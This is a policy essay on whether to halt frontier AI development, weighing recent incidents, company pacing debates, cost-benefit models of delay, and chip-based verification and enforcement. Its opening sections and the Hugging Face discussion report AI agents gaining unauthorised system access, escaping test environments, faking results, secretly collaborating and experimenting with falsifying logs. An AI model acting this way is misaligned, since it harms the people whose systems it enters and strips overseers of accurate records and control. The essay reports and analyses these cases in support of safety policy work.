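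Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone would not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

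Even so, METR judges the present danger of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had built by July. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other failures.

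Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public evidence also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

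A risk judgement based on models' limited capabilities has to be revised as those capabilities grow. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

This evidence supports the claim that nobody can currently show that present methods make more capable AI safe, but it doesn't prove that they cannot. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to pass. This uncertainty is enough for the argument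 if developers have to prove safety before they proceed. People who think that governments must first prove danger will need stronger evidence.

### Companies and states in a race will not stop by themselves

A company that stops alone takes all the losses, while its rivals share the benefit and can take its customers. This pressure has affected Anthropic's policies. From 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it now speaks only of pausing if its rivals verifiably do too.

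The events of the summer made coordination more popular. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. In September Amodei set out a plan in an essay, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states.

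OpenAI had published its own proposals a few days earlier, asking for mandatory national safety requirements and offering to work with other frontier companies, with or without government support. It also said it would support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Both companies promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

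These calls are the best evidence against the claim that companies will never restrain themselves. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents to improve safety. But each company decided for itself how much to slow and for how long, and METR still found Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier rate in October. Some investors suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. Whatever their motives, both companies called for a slowdown rather than a halt, and both asked governments to act, which would hardly be necessary if they expected every rival to follow voluntarily.

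### Stopping alone or keeping the lead

Alexander argued in autumn 2026 that a careful company should not stop on its own if governments don't act. He opposed a position he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should resign, and that a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

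Alexander prefers a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants careful companies to be ahead. They would build a lead, pause together when AI was about to become dangerous, and use the time to work on safety. They would release their system just before less careful rivals caught up. He argues that if the most worried companies and researchers leave now, nobody will be able to do this.

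In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a worldwide pause is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He still thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an exceptionally good reason to continue. He also disputes the trade-off, arguing that resignations draw public attention to the danger and so make a pause more likely. He expects moderate forms of stopping to help, on balance, even if the race goes on. He is unsure how hard alignment will be, and respects people who think that a race leaves almost no chance of solving it.

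In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's plan by asking what would happen if everyone followed its principle. A laboratory in China could also believe that it is the responsible one and must get ahead of dangerous rivals, and then both sides would accelerate. Buterin sees little practical difference between the plan and an openly nationalist race, although he holds his view with only medium confidence. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that he puts a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. He conceded that those companies might fail to agree on one.

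There is a serious possibility that the companies will fail to stop, because the plan requires them to do so when their product is most valuable. Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise to pause even if its rivals continued, but several companies pausing together would each lose less than Anthropic would have lost by pausing alone. The size of the lead also matters. A six-month lead might allow some useful safety work, while a six-week lead would end before an outside team could finish a thorough investigation.

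*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes something between the two positions. A company would stop research that raises capability, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to follow. If nobody did, it would resume. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its team together, and it could show rivals and governments that stopping is possible. Irving denies that a promise to pause only if others do is always easier to obtain, because a company that made one would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions. His own proposal has a similar difficulty, since managers would have to decide how long to wait before concluding that nobody would follow.

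All of these writers would prefer a coordinated pause to a company stopping alone. They disagree about what to do if there is no coordinated pause, and none of them expects the whole industry to stop unprompted.

### People would use the time to lower the risk

Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wants a slower pace to give everyone "more time and breathing room" to solve problems like those at Hugging Face. Researchers could use the time to investigate how the agents' behaviour there arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did not do. The three had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR wants independent teams to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. Cotra thinks the industry needs much more published evidence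 before it can write meaningful safety standards. Governments and companies could also use the time to repair weak computer systems and prepare for biological threats.

Opponents of a halt answer that safety research needs frontier models. Researchers could learn that agents would form a large, secret collaboration only because someone had built agents capable of it. If development had stopped in 2024, that behaviour would still be speculation. More capable models can also help with the research, as Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers suggested. After a halt of several years, scientists might understand obsolete models well but know little about the ones developers would build next. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

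A halt would leave the existing models available, however, and researchers still have much to learn from them. For the first few years, they would probably learn more by studying the models behind known incidents than by building new ones. After that, the objection that research needs new models would become stronger. Models could also change suddenly from one generation to the next, which is a reason both for and against a halt, because it makes research on older models less reliable and building the next one more dangerous. A halt would therefore need some way to test new systems under strict limits if researchers ran out of useful work on old ones.

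Another objection is that capability might jump when the halt ends. Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and could switch them to training once the restrictions ended. If the halt covered large training runs but not research, algorithms would also keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, each chip would be 27 times as useful for training after three years. If the stock of chips also doubled every year, developers would have about 200 times as much effective computation as before the halt. They might then skip the intermediate models that would have revealed new problems one at a time.

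This is a good reason to reject a halt that simply expires. It is a weaker reason to reject one that restricts research and chip stockpiles, or that raises the limit in small steps when it ends. Each of those measures makes the agreement more intrusive, and a leap remains likely if the agreement collapses suddenly. Extra time also does not automatically improve safety, as two of the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises illustrated. The case for a halt is therefore much stronger when the law that imposes it also provides money, access to models and open publication for safety research.

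### Reacting to harms or pre-empting them

Dean Ball objects that democratic government should react to harms rather than pre-empt them, and his objection applies even if the four premises are plausible. A legislature that responds to an actual harm knows what happened and who suffered, and voters can judge whether the remedy fits. A legislature that acts on a forecast must trust the forecasters, and the AI Futures Project has just moved its predicted dates by more than a year in under three months. A pre-emptive halt would also be hard to judge afterwards, because if no catastrophe followed, supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the halt had prevented one or the danger had never existed.

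Governments do pre-empt some harms by licensing nuclear power stations and requiring trials of new drugs before sale, because waiting for deaths would be worse. But regulators of drugs and reactors can draw on a long record of past failures, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Advocates of a halt reply that if AI systems could resist correction, a loss of control might leave legislatures no opportunity to react.

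Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. It did limited damage, outsiders reconstructed much of it, and OpenAI changed its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring in response, which is how a reactive system should work. But OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail, and the agents had experimented with falsifying the records that any reaction would depend on. Cotra predicted in late August that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months. Ball's approach could address part of this through strict duties to report incidents and admit investigators, but it would still depend on smaller failures coming first and on people noticing them in time.

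## Weighing the risk against the cost of delay

Even if all four premises of the argument for halting are true, a halt has a price. Superintelligence might cure diseases, slow ageing and make people much richer, and anyone who dies before it arrives misses all of that. A government deciding whether to extend a halt can compare the two sides with a simple rule. Another year of delay is worth having while

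(fall in catastrophic risk during the year) × (what is at stake) > (what the year costs).

Under this rule, the case for delay depends much more on how fast the risk falls than on how high it is. If a year's work would halve a 5% risk, that is a strong reason to wait a year. A 50% risk that nobody can reduce isn't a reason to wait a year, though it may be a reason never to build.

### A worked example

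Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The first year of delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, which saves 80 million lives in expectation (1% of 8 billion). Each later year saves fewer because it removes a tenth of a smaller risk.

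On the other side, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, or about 30 million if it would prevent half.

| Year of delay | Risk at start and end | Expected lives saved | Worth 60 million? | Worth 30 million? |
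|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 9% | 80 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 9% to 8.1% | 72 million | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 8.1% to 7.29% | 65 million | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 7.29% to 6.56% | 58 million | No | Yes |
| 10 | 3.87% to 3.49% | 31 million | No | Yes |
| 11 | 3.49% to 3.14% | 28 million | No | No |

Delay therefore saves more lives than it loses for three years in the first case and ten in the second. In the first case the fourth year is close, and a stricter count would include it. An AI that killed everyone would prevent no other deaths, so the expected loss from delaying that year is about 93% of 60 million lives, or 56 million.

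The sum also counts every death equally. That is reasonable if AI would restore old people to youth, because an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would lose similar futures. But if AI would only cure particular diseases, an 80-year-old might gain ten years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, so the sum would overstate the harm of delay.

### Changing the assumptions

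Counting future generations raises the stakes enormously. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, a year of delay is worth 60 million lives if it lowers the risk by at least six parts in a billion. In the example, each year of delay meets that threshold for 136 years.

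However, future generations also lose if something else destroys humanity during the wait. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that superintelligence would remove that risk. Delay would then lower the total risk of extinction for only 22 years, because after that AI risk would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two risks. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

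If the risk does not fall during a delay, the delay saves nobody, and the choice is between building now and never building. Building now means a one-time expected loss of 800 million lives. Never building means losing 60 million lives a year, which adds up to a greater loss after a little over 13 years. A halt that also stops safety research comes close to this case.

A halt that might collapse is worse still. Suppose a collapse would set off a race with stockpiled chips and hurried safety work, so that the risk would be 20% instead of 9%. If the chance of collapse after one year is one in ten, the expected risk is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 20% = 10.1%, which is higher than before the halt began. For the year to justify the loss of 60 million lives, the chance of collapse has to be below about 2%. A halt that ended early without setting off a reckless race would not raise the risk this way.

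### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of ending the world. It is best to continue until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the ratio on the right is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If δ is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so they should not use it at all.

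How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The best period of AI use is then 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the best period is only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

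In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of expected welfare without AI to welfare with successful AI. Jones compares growth of 10% a year with a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. He calculates each case with and without a halving of the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
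|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, since it directly offsets the chance of early death. The economic case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on medical gains, and growth forecasts alone can't support it.

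These cutoffs apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. With a cutoff of 29%, launching at a 10% risk is better than giving up superintelligence for good, but waiting until the risk falls to 7% might be better still. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's (2024) *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds pauses for safety work to the model, along with growth that would happen without AI. That growth weakens the case for a large gamble because people would become richer anyway.

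When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life (with γ at 2), but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. The now-or-never choice also explains this rise, because rejecting AI for ever would deny longer lives to every later generation, while a ten-year delay would deny them only to people who died in those years.

### Bostrom on timing

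Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early work on the dangers of superintelligence, allows for waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have an average of 40 years left, and he assumes that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true at any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

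For the choice of date, Bostrom assumes that the initial risk p₀ shrinks at a steady rate r, and that the yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. The launch date that gives the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

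| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once, whereas in the worked example it is to wait at least three years. The difference comes mainly from the death rate. To match 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, so 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. The real figure is about 60 million, or 0.75%, because most people are young or middle-aged and their risk of death is still low. With 0.75% in place of 2.5%, the same formula gives a delay of almost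 five years. The constant death rate, though a common simplification, moves many deaths into the next few years here and so greatly overstates the harm of waiting.

Other changes matter less or partly cancel each other out. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that never falls is no longer worth taking, unless life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

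In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system directly. Bostrom assumes that they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows. If such a system existed today with a 20% or 50% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years. If it were five years away and developers could speed up the work, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause.

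That advice depends on assuming a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. It also treats a finished system as harmless until it is launched. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If a dangerous system can escape during the pause, finishing it quickly brings part of the risk forward.

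Bostrom does not present the paper as policy advice, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret projects and a shift of AI work to the military. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. A critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom argued in their exchange that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia. The critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a response to the paper, adds that many people alive today care about future generations, so humanity's survival should get some weight even if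 only existing people's interests count.

### Option value and precaution

The models so far mostly treat the risk as known. When it is uncertain, waiting has an extra benefit, called option value, because a government can still build later but may be unable to go back once it has built. Jones cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman showing that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are partly irreversible.

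Suppose that a new system has a 50% chance of containing a fault that gives it a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that it is otherwise safe. Launching now would lose 800 million lives in expectation. Repairing the fault takes five years, and a developer who repairs it without first checking for it would lose 300 million lives to the delay. A reliable test takes one year and loses 60 million lives, and half the time it leads to the five-year repair, for an expected total of 60 + ½ × 300 = 210 million. Being able to decide after the test therefore saves 90 million lives compared with repairing without a test. It would save none if the test could not detect the fault, or if the developer intended to launch whatever the result.

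Bostrom simulates a similar problem with imperfect tests, whose results can be a reason either to launch or to keep waiting. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

However, waiting is as irreversible as building for the 60 million people who die during a year of delay. Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the officials in charge will rarely be very old or very sick and may always prefer to wait a little longer. Still, the survivors of a year's delay can correct the decision, which nobody could do after extinction. This favours waiting when people are likely to learn something important in a year, but not waiting indefinitely.

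A precautionary rule applies when nobody can calculate a risk reliably. Under it, uncertainty about a severe and irreversible harm is no excuse for going ahead, and whoever creates the danger must show that it is small. Häggström puts this burden on AI developers and argues that their present tests can't meet it. The rule still needs a threshold for acceptable risk, since no activity is completely safe. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's proposal to accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

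A strict precautionary rule can also conflict with itself, because a ban on superintelligence might leave people exposed to diseases and wars that superintelligence could have prevented. Precaution works better as a rule about who has to provide the evidence than as a substitute for weighing the risks of building superintelligence against the harms of delaying it.

### Whether a government may weigh lives this way

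Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they regulate roads, medicines and pollution. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the same cost-benefit analysis should guide democratic governments' policy on catastrophes. They reject arguments from the vast number of future people as a basis for democratic policy because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. By that standard, a government could not impose a 136-year delay on its voters.

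Ordinary analysis still supports considerable caution. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. As Jones notes in an early draft, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But the method is less reliable for large risks, because at the same rate avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, which most people could never pay.

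A deeper objection is that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people endanger others without permission all the time, for instance by driving to work. This shows that imposing a risk is not always wrong, but one driver poses only a tiny danger, and the people threatened mostly benefit from roads and cars themselves. Neither justification applies to a large risk of extinction. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would block almost any large project, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

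How the benefits are shared affects the calculation of the best delay as well as its fairness. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should shorten the delay. Jones similarly finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble on higher living standards. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people, and Bostrom leaves aside how countries and companies would share them. Someone with no prospect of treatment would face only the danger of a launch. If new treatments reached only half of those who would otherwise die, a year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths instead of 60 million, and the best delay in the worked example would be ten years.

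An unfavourable total is therefore enough to show that a launch is unjustified, but a launch with a favourable total can still be unfair to some of the people it endangers. National governments have a further reason to launch earlier than is best for the world. If all of a country's citizens would receive the treatments but half of humanity would not, its government would want to launch after three years, even though waiting ten would be best when everyone is counted.

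## Whether states could verify and enforce a halt

A national government may want to launch superintelligence earlier than is best for the world, so each party to a halt would want proof that the others were complying. An agreement would therefore need verification, as well as enforcement against any party that cheated.

### Why agreements would track chips

Developers need algorithms, data, skilled people and chips to train a frontier model. Algorithms and data fit on a disk and people can move abroad, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty described earlier, American companies (mainly Nvidia) design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch the smallest circuits. If China,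 the United States and its close allies acted together, other countries would find it almost impossible to produce state-of-the-art chips.

Large clusters of chips also draw a lot of power. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI work out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100.

| Cluster | Power | Equivalent in American homes | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 kilowatts | 14 | 2 years |
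| 5,000 H100s | 5.6 megawatts | 4,400 | 2.3 days |
| 50,000 H100s | 56 megawatts | 44,000 | 6 hours |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Smaller ones are probably too easy to hide, yet in under three days 5,000 chips could reach the amount of training that the draft treaty bans. Satellites can spot construction, but their pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking the chips.

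### One chip from factory to workload check

Fewer than 20 facilities in the world fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors verifying a halt could record each new chip's identifier at the factory. Every company that handled the chip afterwards would document the transfer, and the buyer would enter its owner and location in a central register. Chips would go to declared data centres, where inspectors would count them and check the identifiers of a random sample. Cameras would watch the racks, and monitors at the entrances would check what came in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could set up measures like these within about two years.

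Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. The operator keeps a log of their work, and inspectors repeat a sample of that work in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. If the results match, the log entry is probably true. The inspectors then add up the chip-hours that the log accounts for. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and about 280,000 of them are enough for 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. To rule out a forbidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours. They would need an even higher share if the operator could spread the run over several months or sites.

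No such trusted data centre exists yet, and governments may regard the code that inspectors would re-run as one of their most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that needs no access to code. The operator divides the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in training.

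This works better for a high limit than for a low one, because a single pod of 128 H100s would take about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only three months to perform 10²⁴. The measure also wouldn't stop AI agents from doing research, because they can work through the same text connections as ordinary customers.

### What each kind of check can detect

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 20 verification mechanisms and interviewed 18 experts. They grouped the mechanisms into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

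| Layer | What it can detect | Readiness | What a rival might learn | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Some versions are common, but probably hackable | Only test results, if the security holds | Hide a flaw in the chip's design |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Needs development, but could suit existing chips | Models and code, unless a secure device analyses the traffic | Tamper with the tap or disguise the traffic |
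| Sensors such as power meters | Computation missing from the accounts | Needs development and trusted data centres | Power use, and code if a trusted centre leaks | Keep runs within the margin of error, or fake records that survive a re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | Secrets unrelated to the violation | Use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon | Whatever staff let slip | Choose staff who lie well |
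| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Already exists | Anything that spies can reach | Secrecy and deception |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification. But until researchers solve many technical problems, a determined state could probably get around the verification layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors. The layers that rely on people are easier to start, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks its staff carefully.

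Combining layers of verification helps if they fail independently. Three independent layers that each missed half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the real share missed would be higher. A state could also choose whether to lie about a declared run, misuse a declared cluster or build an undeclared one, so the scheme is only about as reliable as its checks on whichever of these is hardest to detect.

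The survey covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues mostly leave out smaller uses, because checking them would be more intrusive and require more precise methods. The draft treaty's rules start at 16 chips, so their cautious optimism applies to a ban on the largest training runs, not to a halt with limits that low.

### Three ways to break a halt

A secret cluster is easiest to build from chips that were never on the register. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China alone. Inspectors who found 99% of those would still miss the equivalent of 6,600, more than enough for the 5,000-chip cluster in the example.

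Scher and colleagues would look for missing chips with sales records, power data, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and the draft treaty allows inspections within 24 hours when there is a credible concern. A hidden stock of chips also loses value as the chips wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years, and a hidden cluster could do its damage in weeks. Better methods of distributed training also let an operator spread one run over many small sites, none of which looks suspicious.

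Better algorithms would make secret clusters still easier to hide. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, in about two years 5,000 chips will do what takes 50,000 now. A search that could find the larger cluster would probably miss the smaller one. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this, and auditors inside selected organisations would help to enforce it. Their checks are weaker than a count of chips, because someone can work out an algorithm without leaving any physical trace.

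Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to study new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production and compute-intensive experiments could extend that time. This approach makes sense for dangers such as cyberattacks, where defenders can repair weak systems. It is much less reassuring for a halt meant to prevent superintelligence, against which there is no known defence.

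Plan A's proposed solution is to publish research. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher, outsiders could then see whether a company was following a rule. Employees of rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations. Governments would not have to foresee every loophole, because experts could object to a practice as soon as it appeared. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Openness would also help secret projects, as noted earlier. The blog's author expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

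Research could also move to a country outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes denying such countries chips and the machines to make them, and forbidding members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Its plan would give former AI developers paid jobs in safer research. Member countries could use supervised computing clusters for harmless purposes, and countries outside the agreement would face import bans on their AI services.

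Denying a country chips works poorly if it already has them. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is outside the United States and China, so the agreement would need several other members from the start. The threat of arrest may not deter a researcher who never plans to return home, and a few specialists could make a large difference to a small programme. The draft treaty would also require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own clusters, but a state that was leaving in order to race would have a strong reason to refuse.

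### Enforcement from trade to sabotage

Evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. An unexpected power reading, for example, could come from a secret training run or a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand closer checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. For serious violations, they list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a similar progression from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware, with destruction only in extreme cases, but a body with these powers could itself become dangerous.

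The team's precedents are North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran, whose opponents have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme. These examples show that other states will act, but also that determined governments can hold out for a long time, as North Korea did when it got its bomb despite the sanctions. Economic pressure would be too slow to stop a training run that finishes in weeks, so enforcement in an emergency would depend on sabotage or force.

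In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, propose a deterrence scheme centred on sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to reach superintelligence first, because it would expect its rivals to stop it by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, ultimately, missiles. The scheme also includes limits on the spread of chips and model weights, and investment in domestic industry.

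Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a crude version of this deterrence already exists, because frontier training needs large, obvious facilities. To make it more stable, they propose that states agree on which projects are acceptable, build data centres far from cities so that an attack need not kill many people, and use AI to help with inspections. The main attraction of deterrence is that it needs less trust than a treaty, since a government that can stop a rival's project doesn't have to believe the rival's promises.

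Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the idea worth studying but doubts its assumptions. Every major government would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that its rivals believed this too, and that those rivals would risk war to prevent it. The threshold for acting is also much less clear than a nuclear test, so leaders might not recognise it or might prefer to ignore it. Mowshowitz thinks a real threat could fail because nobody believed it.

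He also questions how much sabotage would achieve. A state can hide or harden its data centres and keep backups, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. Human saboteurs will become less useful as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. A larger attack might succeed, but missile strikes on data centres could start a full-scale war.

A simple calculation shows how effective the threat would have to be. Suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth G to a government, that being stopped costs it C, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q. The government has reason to hold back only if

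q > G/(G + C).

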